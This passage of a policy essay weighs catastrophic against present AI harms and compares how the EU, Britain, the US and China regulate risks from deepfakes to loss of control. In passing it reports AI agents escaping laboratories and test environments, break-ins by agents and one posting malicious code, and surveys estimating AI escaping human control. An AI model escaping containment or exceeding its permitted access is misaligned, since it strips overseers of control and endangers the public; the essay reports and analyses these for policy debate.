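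Ranking by worst case ignores probability, so the catastrophe would come first even if its chance were one in a billion. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite, however unlikely. Bengio replies that the risk from AI isn't tiny, and cites the survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance. That figure is shaky, but it is 500 times the break-even point in this example, so it could be far too high without changing the order.

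Benthall (2026) makes a better objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He calculates risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He argues that in the case of extinction, people put an enormous value on what is exposed, up to all human life until the sun burns out, but identify the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess. A specific account of how the catastrophe would happen, with steps others could test, would answer part of his objection.

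The third row of the table supports starting with the clinics, whose patients are 80 times as likely to die from the faulty system as from the catastrophe. But concern for the poor doesn't settle the question by itself. If the catastrophe killed people at random, the expected deaths among the poorest tenth of humanity would be 100,000, ten times the number in the clinics. The stronger argument for starting with the clinics is that a known company is imposing a known risk on people who never agreed to it, and the company could stop. Bengio would answer that people's future well-being and liberty are human rights too.

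Evidence can't show which of these principles is right, but it can change how people apply them. Someone who cares most about the worst-off might rank the risks differently after learning that a catastrophe would hit poor countries hardest.

The other two positions also change the expected death tolls. If the clinic deaths reduced trust in medicine enough to raise the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 1.02%, they would add 20,000 expected deaths, twice the direct toll. If better emergency planning could halve the deaths in a catastrophe, it would save 500,000 lives in expectation without making the catastrophe less likely.

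Even then, the biggest risk isn't always the best place to spend money. Suppose $10 million would either repair the clinic system completely or cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999%. Repairing the clinics would save 10,000 lives, while reducing the risk would save 100 in expectation. Two people could agree that the catastrophe is the greater danger and still spend the $10 million on the clinics.

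### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He finds the request odd, since nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of exploited child workers. Researchers can test whether discussing catastrophic risks draws attention away from other risks.

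Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one version of the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They presented AI's risks to participants in different ways, including dramatic warnings, and measured what people worried about. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

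According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high even among people who had seen the dramatic warnings. Participants consistently put threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

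This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening stories about extinction make people forget about discrimination. The sample was large, and Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. But a warning in an online survey is much weaker exposure than years of headlines, and people in other countries may react differently.

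American polling also suggests that the two concerns go together. In September 2026, about eight in ten US adults said the government should prioritise protecting workers, and about as many said it should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Respondents could call both important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they had to.

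Warnings about extinction may not even be the best way to win support for action against extreme risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long. They found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health or relationships.

None of this addresses Bender's complaint, which is about regulators. People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money for grants. Even Bengio had to choose what to tell the Security Council, and discrimination was not among the three global threats he named.

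Still, the total amount of attention can grow. Suppose a committee held ten hearings on AI last year, eight of them on social harms. This year, alarmed by talk of extinction, it holds twenty, ten of them on social harms. A critic could fairly say that social harms have lost priority, since their share of the hearings fell from 80% to 50%, but they have received more attention, with two more hearings than last year.

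To test the claim about governments, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and regulators' staffing before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. That estimate is difficult because a month Congress spends on the bill from Sanders and Casar might otherwise have gone to a law against biased hiring software, or to something unrelated to AI. Bender's case would be much stronger if researchers found that regulators had moved staff from discrimination cases to hypothetical risks and then closed fewer discrimination cases.

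## Do governments act on all the risks they have signed up to?

Governments act on some of these risks much more than on others. The European Union, Britain, the United States and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. All four now have binding rules against sexual deepfakes and make some official effort to deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks. They differ widely on bias, disinformation and loss of control, and they rarely use the law to deal with job loss or AI's environmental costs.

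Three questions can help show whether a government is acting on a risk it has acknowledged: whether a law requires anyone to address the risk, whether a body with money and staff works on it, and whether anyone has enforced the rules. A government can do well on only some of these. Britain, for example, has an expert institute that tests frontier models, but the institute can't order a company to change its model.

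### The European Union: some rules delayed, others enforced

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law in the four jurisdictions. It deals with social harms mainly by regulating particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Act classes other uses as "high-risk", such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Companies may sell systems for these uses but will have to meet extra requirements.

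The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, and labelling by certain AI generators already on the market |
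| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates are 16 and 12 months later than the EU first planned. According to the law firm Cooley, the law that moved them came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on hiring and credit were due to apply. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

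So if biased software screens a woman's job application in early 2027, she can't rely on the high-risk rules, though equality and data protection law still protect her.

The EU is still acting on social harms. The regulation that introduced the delay also added the ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells an app designed to undress people in photographs, or if it sells an ordinary image generator that foreseeably produces banned images and hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Images of adults are covered only if they are realistic and show identifiable people. The regulation also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check their systems for bias.

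The EU kept to its schedule for extreme risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). So the EU's rules on biological weapons and loss of control became enforceable more than a year before its main rules on biased hiring software.

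The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

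Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Zhang Ying explains in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, and that OpenAI was still testing its model when the agents escaped.

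This gap matters more for loss of control than for most social harms. Biased hiring software hurts nobody until an employer uses it, so a law that applies from the point of sale is early enough, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory can do damage before there is anything to sell. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the EU's binding rules on loss of control don't cover the clearest examples so far.

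### Britain: crime stays in, bias goes out

Britain has relied mostly on existing laws and regulators rather than on one general AI act. Its main contribution is a research body, the AI Safety Institute, which it launched around the time of the Bletchley summit. The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. At the launch, it said the institute would study risks ranging from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

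In February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images.

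The government kept some social harms in the institute's remit. It kept fraud and child abuse images because they are crimes, but removed bias. The institute also continued to research loss of control, as in its test of the agent that posted malicious code on GitHub. But it depends on companies' cooperation for early access to their models, and it has no power to stop a release.

Other British laws cover some of what the institute dropped. The Equality Act covers discrimination by employers, including discrimination caused by biased software. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and Parliament passed a law against creating one in 2025. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. The law covers disinformation less well,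 since the main offence applies only to people who knowingly send false messages intending to cause harm.

### The United States: voluntary promises and one order

The American government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

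The US government became more active in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developers agree (Newsday, 2026). A memorandum on AI in national security followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the two together as a turn towards caution. That fits the executive order better than the memorandum, which also directed the Pentagon to get frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

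Then, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented and said it ended all public access to the models, presumably because a company can't easily check every user's nationality. The think tank said the government's concern began with an earlier Mythos model's skill at hacking.

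This measure was compulsory, unlike most of what the US government has done about frontier AI, but it was narrow. Export controls keep a dangerous capability away from foreigners, but they don't make a company reduce the danger, and they don't protect Americans from one another. The order also came after the model's initial release, so it doesn't count as the kind of restriction the Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panel about. The median expert had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

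In August the government reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary checks but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write good laws. The complaint is fair, because without the text nobody outside the government can tell which risks on the shared list officials check for.

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then accepted:

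- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments names a risk, so a company could keep its word even if its auditors spent a year on biological weapons and never looked at bias. The commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord could still become legally binding, since the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead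 of regulating them.

The clearest federal law on social harms is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The federal government has been pulling back from action on most other social harms. It has told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk guide and has set out to fight some state AI laws. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws.

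### What American security practitioners think

For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed people who work on these threats. They invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those, 87% were working or had worked for the US government. The lead authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project.

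Respondents' worries only partly match what the US government does. When asked to choose the top three AI threats to national security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as biological or cyber weapons, which the government also treats as a priority. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, but the government wants its standards agency to stop mentioning misinformation. Of the 42 respondents who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI, while the government has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily.

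Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050, and chose the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The survey's best-known finding is that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

That 61% refers only to the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions:

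| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. The middle row is also ambiguous, because someone who picked "1% to under 5%" both times might think the risk is 1% and that society should accept up to 4%. Only 25 people clearly thought the risk was greater than society should accept.

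The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), went further, attributing the view to "a majority of national security experts". It also said that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the full report, 33% is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that this will happen. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

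Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about AI risk may have been more willing to take part in the survey. But it closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the same people might be more worried now. The survey is decent evidence that a good number of experienced officials think their country is accepting too much risk, though it can't show that most do.

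The Pentagon has publicly taken a different view, writing in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is more agreement on nuclear weapons. In the survey, 96% wanted only humans to decide on their use, and in July a Senate committee approved a ban on AI making launch decisions.

### China: strict content rules, and a law to come

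China has regulated what AI produces for longer than the other three. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep it from producing content that threatens state power, and must take steps against discrimination and false information. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Anyone offering a tool that alters people's faces or voices must prompt users to get those people's consent. Since September 2025, AI-made text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels, some apparent to users and some hidden in the file.

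The Chinese authorities enforce these rules. In June 2025 the internet regulator reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. China has a much longer enforcement record than the EU, but its regulator doesn't separate scams and deepfakes from political speech that the Communist Party dislikes. Other countries would consider some of its action against disinformation to be censorship.

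China has fewer binding measures on extreme risks. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI's risks. The official safety framework includes biological weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

That may be changing. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Standards that cover the whole life cycle would apply to models still in testing, which EU law may not cover.

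The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay isn't binding, but officials read *Qiushi* for signs of what the leadership considers acceptable to say. China also has a domestic reason for concern. *Wired* reported in August that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped its test environment. The content of the promised law will be better evidence than the essay of how seriously the government takes the danger.

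### Which risks lead to action

The table shows the firmest measure each government has taken on six of the listed risks. "Testing" means a public body examines models but has no power to block them.

| Risk | EU | Britain | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Ban on the tools | Criminal law | Criminal law | Content and consent rules |
| Cyberattacks | Duties for developers | Testing | Testing, one export order | General duties in law |
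| CBRN weapons | Duties for developers | Testing | Testing | Voluntary framework |
| Loss of control | Duties, with disputed reach | Testing | Voluntary accord, if the audits cover it | Voluntary framework, law promised |
| Disinformation | Labelling rules | Narrow offences | Being removed from guidance | Content and labelling rules |
| Bias | Some bans, main rules from 2027 | General equality law | General civil rights law | Clause in AI rules |

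Only the risks in the first two rows have led to action everywhere, and some of the action on cyberattacks is weak. Action on the other four varies from place to place. China has the firmest measures against disinformation, while the US federal government has almost none. The EU has legal duties covering loss of control, but the American companies have only made promises that may or may not cover it.

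Governments often name job loss and environmental damage as risks but seldom attach AI rules to them, so the table leaves them out. The EU's high-risk rules will govern how software chooses among job applicants, but they don't address job losses. The AI Act requires developers to document their models' energy use but doesn't limit it. In the Paris and New Delhi texts, governments mostly offered observatories and retraining.

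The strength of the evidence explains only part of this pattern. Sexual deepfakes have many known victims, and governments have passed firm laws against them. But governments also fund testing for biological weapons risks, although nobody has documented an AI-assisted attack, while discrimination, which has real victims, has become less of a priority for the British and American governments. It seems to matter more whether a government can treat the problem as a crime or a security threat. Hardly anyone defends an app that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls, and every government already has police and intelligence agencies to stop attacks. To limit job loss, a government would have to discourage employers from using a technology that it is spending heavily to promote.

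Looking only at AI rules also makes governments seem less active than they are. A translator who loses her work to a chatbot may get unemployment benefit and a training course, and neither would appear in a list of AI laws. A fairer comparison would include budgets, since a country could easily spend more on retraining than Britain spends on testing frontier models.
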